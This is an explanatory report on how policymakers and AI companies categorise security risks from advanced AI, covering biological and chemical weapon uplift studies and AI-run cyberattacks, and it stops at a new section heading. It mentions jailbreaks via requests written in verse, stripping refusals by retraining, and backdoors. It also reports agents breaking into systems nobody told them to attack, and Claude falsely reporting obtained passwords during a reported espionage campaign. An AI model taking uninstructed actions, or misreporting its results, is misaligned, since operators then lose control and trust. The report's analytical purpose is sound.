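# Security risks from advanced AI systems and how policymakers and companies categorise them

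## What counts as a security risk from advanced AI

Security risks from advanced AI are the ways the most capable AI systems could cause severe harm to people, infrastructure or states. A person may use a system as a weapon, a system may act outside its operators' control, or an intruder may steal or secretly alter one. Governments and AI companies keep lists of these risks and use them to decide what to test for and guard against. Most of the lists include biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The lists otherwise differ, partly because the people who write them disagree about the dangers and partly because they sort the same dangers by different rules.

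### Models, weights and copies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many tasks, such as writing prose, programming computers and answering chemistry questions, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves, so a frontier model from 2023 is an ordinary one today.

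Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights as they go. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs far less, though the most capable models still need specialised hardware. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model.

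When Rescorla wrote in July 2026, the developers of all the most capable models kept their weights secret and offered access over the internet. This lets a developer filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls, because anyone may download, run and modify the weights. (With a fully open-source model, the developer also publishes the training procedure.) Someone who runs the model on private hardware can leave out the filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests remains after download because it is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. Rescorla judges that this is fairly easy with current models and reduces their abilities only slightly. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gains the same freedoms.

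### Harm by the system and harm to the system

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developers and users authorised, in a way they cannot readily stop or correct. Loss of control mainly concerns AI agents, which are models with tools that let them run commands, edit files or send messages with little supervision.

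In both cases the AI system causes the harm, but it can also be the target. Intruders may steal its weights or tamper with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as secretly interfering with a system's development to influence its behaviour. One form is the backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave in a particular way under certain conditions.

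US officials are building their incident planning on this difference. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the federal standards agency, separates cyberattacks that target AI systems from harms through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a separate part of its revised guidance for each, because a technically secure system can still do damage. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". A recent executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, directs federal agencies to write this in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term implies nothing about how capable a system is.)

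NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also defines incidents that originate with an AI system. In a "control incident", agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. An unauthorised payment could qualify, as could an unauthorised message to an outsider. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* identifies "uninstructed" as the critical word. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed. The same break-in can therefore be a control incident if the agent acts without instruction, but not if an attacker told it to.

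This threshold is much lower than the one set by Bengio and colleagues, whose loss-of-control scenario requires systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If an agent oversteps its task and its operator shuts it down within the hour, that is a control incident in the American sense but not a loss of control in theirs. An official may therefore count several cases where a scientist looking at the same events counts none.

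### "Safety" and "security"

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against attackers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation and checks whether the results match. This safety measure fails against Eve, an attacker who rewrites the message and computes a new checksum to match. To protect against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob have. A product can have one kind of protection without the other. For example, a self-driving car may drive well in normal traffic but still be open to remote hijacking.

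People who work on AI have not kept to this usage. Lin and colleagues trace "AI safety" to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about future machines of superhuman ability. The aim then was to protect humanity from the system, and human attackers were a secondary concern. Some researchers kept using the term as the field took up other dangers, until it covered nearly all of them. Bengio and colleagues now call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and they reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference such as hacking or leaks. Lin and colleagues prefer to divide the field by intent, which puts deliberate misuse under security.

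Their proposal leaves some deliberate misuse outside both AI safety and AI security. They define AI security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Someone who downloads an open-weight model with no safeguards and asks it for help with a poison is not attacking an AI system. Because the person intends the harm, it is not a safety failure under their definition either. Rescorla accepts the division by malice as conventional but finds the line blurry because chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests. This gives honest users a reason to push and rephrase, so they end up using the same methods as attackers.

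In government, "security" has also come to mean something closer to "serious enough to concern the state". As the UK's technology secretary, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee chair to explain why the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also included possible risks "from the models themselves", with no malicious person involved, which an engineer would classify as safety risks.

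In June 2025, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center's work focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", along with possible backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems. In this policy sense, a risk counts as a security risk because of the gravity of the harm, whether the cause is an attack or an accident.

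### Judging what a model adds

Assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. The idea comes from computer security, where Rescorla says the model describes the attackers, their capabilities and their objectives. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers to speak of modelling "risk pathways", because "threat model" implies an attacker and some AI risks have none. Many people in AI policy use "threat model" whether or not the risk involves an attacker.

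Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities. The tricks can be crude. Rescorla cites an experiment in which researchers got past the refusals of a variety of models by writing the forbidden request in verse. This kind of success shows that a model will produce the material, but assessors need the idea of uplift to judge whether the material would help anyone.

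Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they already had. In an uplift study, researchers give people the same task with and without the model and compare the results. What counts as uplift depends heavily on the baseline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines uplift more loosely as the help a model provides beyond a person's existing knowledge, a definition that would also cover help from a library. Bengio and colleagues suggest a stricter comparison, with people who have the internet but no AI.

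The test that FedScoop describes is a common kind of evidence, but it is far from a measure of uplift. Scale AI, a data company, built it with the US government's centre, now called CAISSI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends, and the best of roughly 30 models reached about 67% accuracy. This score doesn't show what a novice could make with the answers, because no novice tried to use them.

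Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. Suppose a new open-weight model gives a beginner a lot of help with malicious software, but three models that are already free to download give the same help. The new model's uplift over a web search is large, but its marginal risk is close to zero. This reasoning is sound for any single release but less reassuring across a series of releases, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

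### Four ways of sorting one attack

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group steals the weights of a frontier model, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests and uses it to break into the computer network that links a region's hospitals. The group installs ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays. Doctors lose access to patient records and the hospitals stop admitting emergency patients.

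The best-known way to classify such an event is by who or what causes the harm. Bengio and colleagues sort this way in the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and that draws on advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. They have three groups:

- Malicious use, where people deliberately employ AI to do harm. It takes in fraud and fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
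- Malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. It runs from unreliable answers to loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which arise from widespread use across society and the economy, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. (EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

The hospital attack is malicious use. Bengio and colleagues have no separate group for the theft that made it possible, but they discuss attacks on AI systems in a box in their section on cyberattacks. They say the groups are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

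Officials more often sort risks by weapon or domain, as the Department of Commerce did with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under this rule, the attack on the hospitals is a cyber risk, and so is a break-in by an AI agent that nobody told to attack anything, which Bengio and colleagues would call a malfunction. If the same gang had used the same stolen model to make a nerve agent, the case would fall under a different heading, even though the culprits and their motive were the same. The rule is practical because people who know how to defend a network seldom know how to detect a pathogen.

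Some definitions classify risks by the scale of damage, regardless of who caused it or how. Chin reserves "catastrophic" for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and "existential" for threats to humanity's long-term potential. Laws and company policies often set a far lower threshold for catastrophic harm, at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If 60 patients die because ambulances have to drive further, the attack meets the lower threshold but falls far short of Chin's. If technicians restore the records from backups overnight, it meets neither, even though the criminals did the same thing. Anyone classifying a risk in advance therefore has to guess the outcome, which depends largely on how well the victim has prepared.

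AI companies tend to use a fourth rule, which classifies a risk by the capability that enables the harm, because they can test for a capability before release. Chin treats capabilities as hazards, meaning potential sources of harm that may never lead to any. Skill in biology, for example, serves medical research as well as weapon-making. Companies then set capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Under this rule, the category of the hospital case depends on what the stolen model did. If it broke in through an unknown flaw in the network's software, the relevant capability is finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which the hospitals' own security staff could have used to find and fix the flaw. If the thieves only needed it to write a convincing email that got a password from a clerk, the capability is persuasive writing,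 which a test of hacking skill would have missed. The rule also fits poorly with harm through incompetence, such as false medical advice, because that harm comes from what the model cannot do.

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. These include intent, whether the model succeeds or fails at its task, and whether the harm starts with a human or an AI. This approach keeps more information but still requires judgement calls. For example, Chin rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity, which is hard to reconcile with a pathogen that spreads.

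Lists used in practice tend to mix different ways of categorising risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in Chin's summary, names four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Weapons and cyber offence are domains, whereas loss of control is a cause. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without instruction therefore fits under both cyber offence and loss of control. The list has no category for the theft of the model in the hospital case, even though the attack could not have happened without it.

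## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Lists of AI security risks often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together because each can harm large numbers of people at once. A chemical weapon poisons its victims. A biological weapon infects them with a disease-causing organism or exposes them to a toxin that an organism produces. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material, and a nuclear weapon produces a nuclear explosion. Very few people know how to make any of these weapons, and the main concern about AI is that a frontier model could give an attacker expert advice that is otherwise hard to get.

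### From intent to attack

An attacker must want to cause mass harm, learn how to do it, obtain the materials, produce a usable weapon and deliver it. A model that makes one of these stages much easier may add little danger if another stage remains as hard as before.

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. AI could raise the risk without changing anyone's motives. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, fears that there are many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that one of them will eventually kill millions if AI makes it easy. His argument depends on how many such people there are and how much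 easier AI makes the task, and nobody has measured either well. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its model how to make dangerous pathogens, but such questions could come from students or testers.

An AI agent could in principle start such a project without a malicious person. In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had done so, bought biological materials, or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

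A language model can most obviously help at the knowledge stage. Much of the relevant science is public but scattered across many papers, and a model can collect it, explain it and answer follow-up questions. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, told the New York Times that one suggested further steps in a hypothetical attack without being asked, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic respond that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Neither Relman nor the companies give a measurement of how much such outputs would help an attacker.

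A chatbot cannot supply materials, but it can advise on getting them. Synthetic DNA is sold commercially, and a buyer can contract out parts of the laboratory work. DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Anthropic tests whether its models could help a customer get past the screening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports some success for 2 of 10 pathogens, which was below the lower of the company's two levels of concern.

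Production takes equipment, space and repeated attempts, and it can injure the person who tries it. A model can help explain why an experiment failed, but someone still has to notice the problem and correct it by hand. A model can also help plan delivery, but exposing enough people to enough of the agent is physically difficult.

Anthropic asked five teams to work through catastrophic biological scenarios with Mythos 5. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported the most uplift in delivery and the least in acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. Nobody carried out a plan, so the reported uplift applies only to planning.

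### Why biology gets the most attention

A contagious pathogen multiplies in its victims, so a small release can grow into an epidemic. According to Transformer, smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. Amodei is most concerned about biological weapons because they could cause great destruction and are hard to defend against. Their physical requirements are also modest compared with those of a nuclear weapon. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* notes that the necessary toolkits sell online for a few hundred dollars.

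Chemistry gets less attention than biology because a chemical agent does not multiply, not because models are worse at chemistry. An attacker who wants more victims has to make more of the agent. The chemists who red-teamed Mythos 5 rated its uplift at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the typical rating in biology. Anthropic also ran a small trial in which seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with the internet alone. The chemists with the model generally reported moderate uplift. Their plans looked plausible on paper but ran into problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve.

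Nuclear weapons require highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial plants, which states build and guard, and better advice does little to remove that obstacle. A radiological weapon is much simpler, but the attacker still needs a strong radioactive source, and regulators license and track these. The contamination would usually stay local and kill far fewer people than an epidemic could. Governments also classify much of what is known about nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for a company to test a model's knowledge of them. Anthropic's own documents reflect this difference in attention. A February 2026 system card included a heading on radiological and nuclear risks, but the company's weapons chapter in June covers only chemistry and biology.

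### Known agents and new ones

Warnings about AI and weapons often fail to separate the claim that AI lets people with little training make existing chemical or biological agents from the claim that it helps experts design new ones. The two claims need different evidence. Anthropic tracks the two abilities as separate capability levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

If AI helps unskilled people, the danger comes from the number of potential attackers, and the natural way to measure it is to test novices in a laboratory. If it helps experts, there are far fewer potential attackers, but each could do more damage, perhaps with an agent that evades existing detectors and vaccines. Evaluators can learn almost nothing about this second danger from a trial in which novices fail, and little about what a novice could do from an impressive design by a team of PhDs.

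Early sceptics argued that a chatbot could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine could not. The first studies of novices were done on paper, and the public studies of 2023 and 2024 mostly tested whether people could plan or find information. Models have improved a great deal since. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models scored up to 60% above its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. Models first reached that baseline in 2024. The institute also found that models outperformed such experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting.

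Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with access to AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those with access to the internet alone. The comparison measures AI's uplift over the internet, and AISI checked feasibility in a real laboratory. But the fivefold figure covers only writing the protocol, which a novice would still have to carry out.

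### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the laboratory work. The researchers ran the trial through Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that advised on the design but had no authority over it.

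The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in four-hour sessions on tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol and no one to teach them. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

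The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better at cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group's advantage was more consistent on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

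Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main result. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the data also fit anything from a chance about a quarter lower to one more than two and a half times as high.

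The trial's null result is weak evidence against a moderate effect, and it does not prove that chatbots give novices no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the observed rates were much lower. At those rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

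The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. The upper end of the interval around the main result is 2.62, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%. A fivefold increase, like the one AISI found for writing protocols, would have meant about a third of the AI group finishing. The trial makes an increase that large very unlikely for these models, tasks and this kind of user.

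The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks, so a real project would be harder. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and become much better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Even a large laboratory effect would not translate directly into attacks, because skill is only one of the obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though this is an informed guess.

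### Is tacit skill the real barrier?

Many biologists would attribute the trial's result to tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to put in writing. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The newspaper adds that a textbook alone cannot teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one. If tacit knowledge is the barrier, a chatbot with more knowledge of virology may not help a novice much.

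Some of Hong and colleagues' observations fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI users found the models less helpful by week eight than in week two, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

Other results from the same trial are evidence against it. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it.

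Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They work with SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol and recognise common failures would take weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure would take years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

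They cite the number of people with these skills, including the 131,500 who earned American degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. Most of those people had teachers and could ask for help openly, which someone working in secret could not do. The amateurs they mention, who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home, are a closer comparison. The dispute depends on whether the easiest dangerous project would need the expert judgement Imperiale describes, and the evidence that would settle this is hard to publish safely.

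*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) explains the null result differently, arguing that the models often gave bad advice. For this joint project between SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank, researchers re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to use a computer to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right pieces, but only 12 of them completed the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

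The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

That figure may overstate the novices' ability, since people who chose the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 17 still failed. But the reanalysis shows that much of the failure happened before manual skill became a factor. This matters because advice is the part that improves with each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models did worse on badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, though this would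 need to be tested.

Novices also perform worse with a model than the model does alone. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices using AI scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% with no human involved. The novices would have scored far higher by copying a recent model's answers, but they couldn't do that in a laboratory, where the user has to describe what went wrong before the model can diagnose it. Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies nevertheless found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI access, so the null result from Hong and colleagues is not the only laboratory evidence.

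### What developers found in 2026

As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model has reached that level. It relies on expert red-teaming, planning exercises and automated tests, including the virology test, on which Mythos 5 scored 56%. It did not repeat the kind of trial that Hong and colleagues ran, so its classification doesn't show that novices would now succeed in a laboratory.

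The findings about experts are more worrying. In one exercise, Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with AI specialists and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat every pair with a plant disease specialist on scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that AI made up for missing specialist knowledge. But with only six pairs, the ranking could easily be due to chance, and nobody tested the designs in a laboratory.

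Specialised AI tools for biology and chemistry could also help people design new chemical and biological agents. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He told the New York Times that newer versions could help fight cancer but might also create novel toxins. A drug-discovery system set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it can generate 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review. A chemist would still have to make one and test whether it works as predicted.

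Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to propose complicated designs instead of simple ones that were more likely to work, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic nonetheless thinks that the model, though below the company's threshold, could speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve the team's chances.

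The judgement had not changed by September. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well in tests on novel weapons as Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, and had not overcome its weaknesses. It struggled to generate new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the Active Site trial, described a similar problem with the 2025 models, which would quickly produce answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

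In all these cases, a company assesses its own product against a threshold it wrote. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, use more people in its human trials and commission independent risk assessments. More participants would help most with exercises like the one on crop disease, where the strongest sign that AI can replace a specialist came from six pairs of people.

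## Cyberattacks carried out or aided by AI

In a cyberattack, someone enters or disrupts computers without permission, usually to spy, steal, extort money or cause damage. Cyberattacks require nothing like the laboratory work that most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at, so a capable enough AI agent could carry out an attack from start to finish. Researchers can also test for this safely by letting a model attack a network built for the purpose, which makes the evidence more direct than it is for biological weapons.

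Intelligence services want secrets, and some armed forces want to be able to shut down an enemy's power or communications. Both already employ skilled people, so AI mainly lets them do more at once. Criminal groups mostly want money. Many have little skill of their own and stand to gain more from a model that supplies it. (Agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack, which is a problem of loss of control.)

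### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker first needs a way in. This is often a vulnerability, a mistake in a program or its settings that lets someone do what the owner never intended. Finding a new one in well-tested software has been slow work for specialists, who read large amounts of code to find mistakes its developers missed. A model reads code much faster, and its user can run many copies on many programs at once. Attackers can also get in without a vulnerability by tricking an employee into revealing a password, and models can write the messages they use to do this.

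The attacker then needs an exploit, a program or series of actions that takes advantage of the flaw. Many flaws are useless to attackers because nobody can find a reliable way to exploit them. Few people can write exploits for well-protected software, so less skilled criminals have depended on tools that others made. They would no longer need those tools if a model could write working exploits for them.

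The first computer an attacker reaches rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker has to map the network, collect passwords and permissions, and move from machine to machine without being detected. This can take a person days or weeks, which limits how many victims a group can handle at a time. If AI agents do this work, the limit becomes the cost of computing.

AI probably changes the last stage of a cyberattack least, because deleting or encrypting files was never the difficult part. But it can help a spy sort through a million stolen emails, and it could matter more for attacks on industrial machinery, where an intruder has to understand the equipment to damage it.

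### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several a second. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. They had told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

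The campaign is good evidence that AI can take over much of the labour of an intrusion, but weaker evidence that it can replace skill, because the operators were skilled and had built the system that directed the model. Claude also slowed them down by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work and by presenting public information as secret, so someone had to check its results.

The 80 to 90% figure comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail to verify it. The figure also measures the share of the work regardless of difficulty, and the campaign may have depended on the few decisions that people made.

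### The UK's simulated networks

AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

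Each challenge tests a particular skill in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps together. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. The one it calls "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the limit works like a budget.)

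The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Published | Model | Full completions of The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions of Cooling Tower |
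|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three completions and six could easily be luck. The newer Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is a clearer sign of progress, because no model had finished that range before. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects it would do better with a higher limit.

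A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten could be good enough for a criminal with hundreds of possible victims, provided that the seven failures have no consequences. Failures have no consequences in AISI's ranges because nobody is watching the network, the defensive software that many companies run is missing, and a model isn't penalised for doing something that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

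AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The range, the simulated network used for testing, had no active monitoring. Some small organisations don't monitor their networks either, so the test reflects the danger to them better than the danger to a large bank. AISI is building harder ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders.

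### How fast the abilities are growing

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. It uses a separate set of narrower tasks to estimate the length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, though the model itself may take much more or much less time on such a task.

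In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means it would grow nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

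The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months has held up to some checks. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the research non-profit METR's own tests of software engineering, a broader but related skill.

The measurements are much less certain for the strongest models because the tasks have become too easy for them. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its results comparable with older models'. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the others. The trend is good evidence of rapid progress on self-contained hacking problems, but nobody can extend it to predict when a model will defeat a defended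 network.

### Flaws found with Mythos Preview

AISI's tests use systems with deliberate weaknesses, but Mythos Preview has also found flaws in real software that experts had missed for decades. SC Media's *Senate testimony alleges AI model breached NSA systems in hours* reports that Mythos has uncovered thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' attention to security. NDTV Profit's *Mythos Jitters* reports that, after a single prompt, the model exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

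The age of these flaws is more informative than their number. A count of thousands can include many that are trivial or nearly impossible to exploit, but people had been checking OpenBSD's code for 27 years without finding its flaw.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and built a defensive programme, Project Glasswing, around it. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 April and names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the participants, who use the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The donations could help the volunteers who maintain much of the free software that large companies depend on and who have to deal with each new vulnerability report.

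Another launch partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, began testing Mythos in April. According to CyberScoop, the company reached conclusions similar to AISI's about the jump in ability. Palo Alto Networks has a financial interest in such findings because it sells protection against these attacks.

### A disputed claim about classified systems

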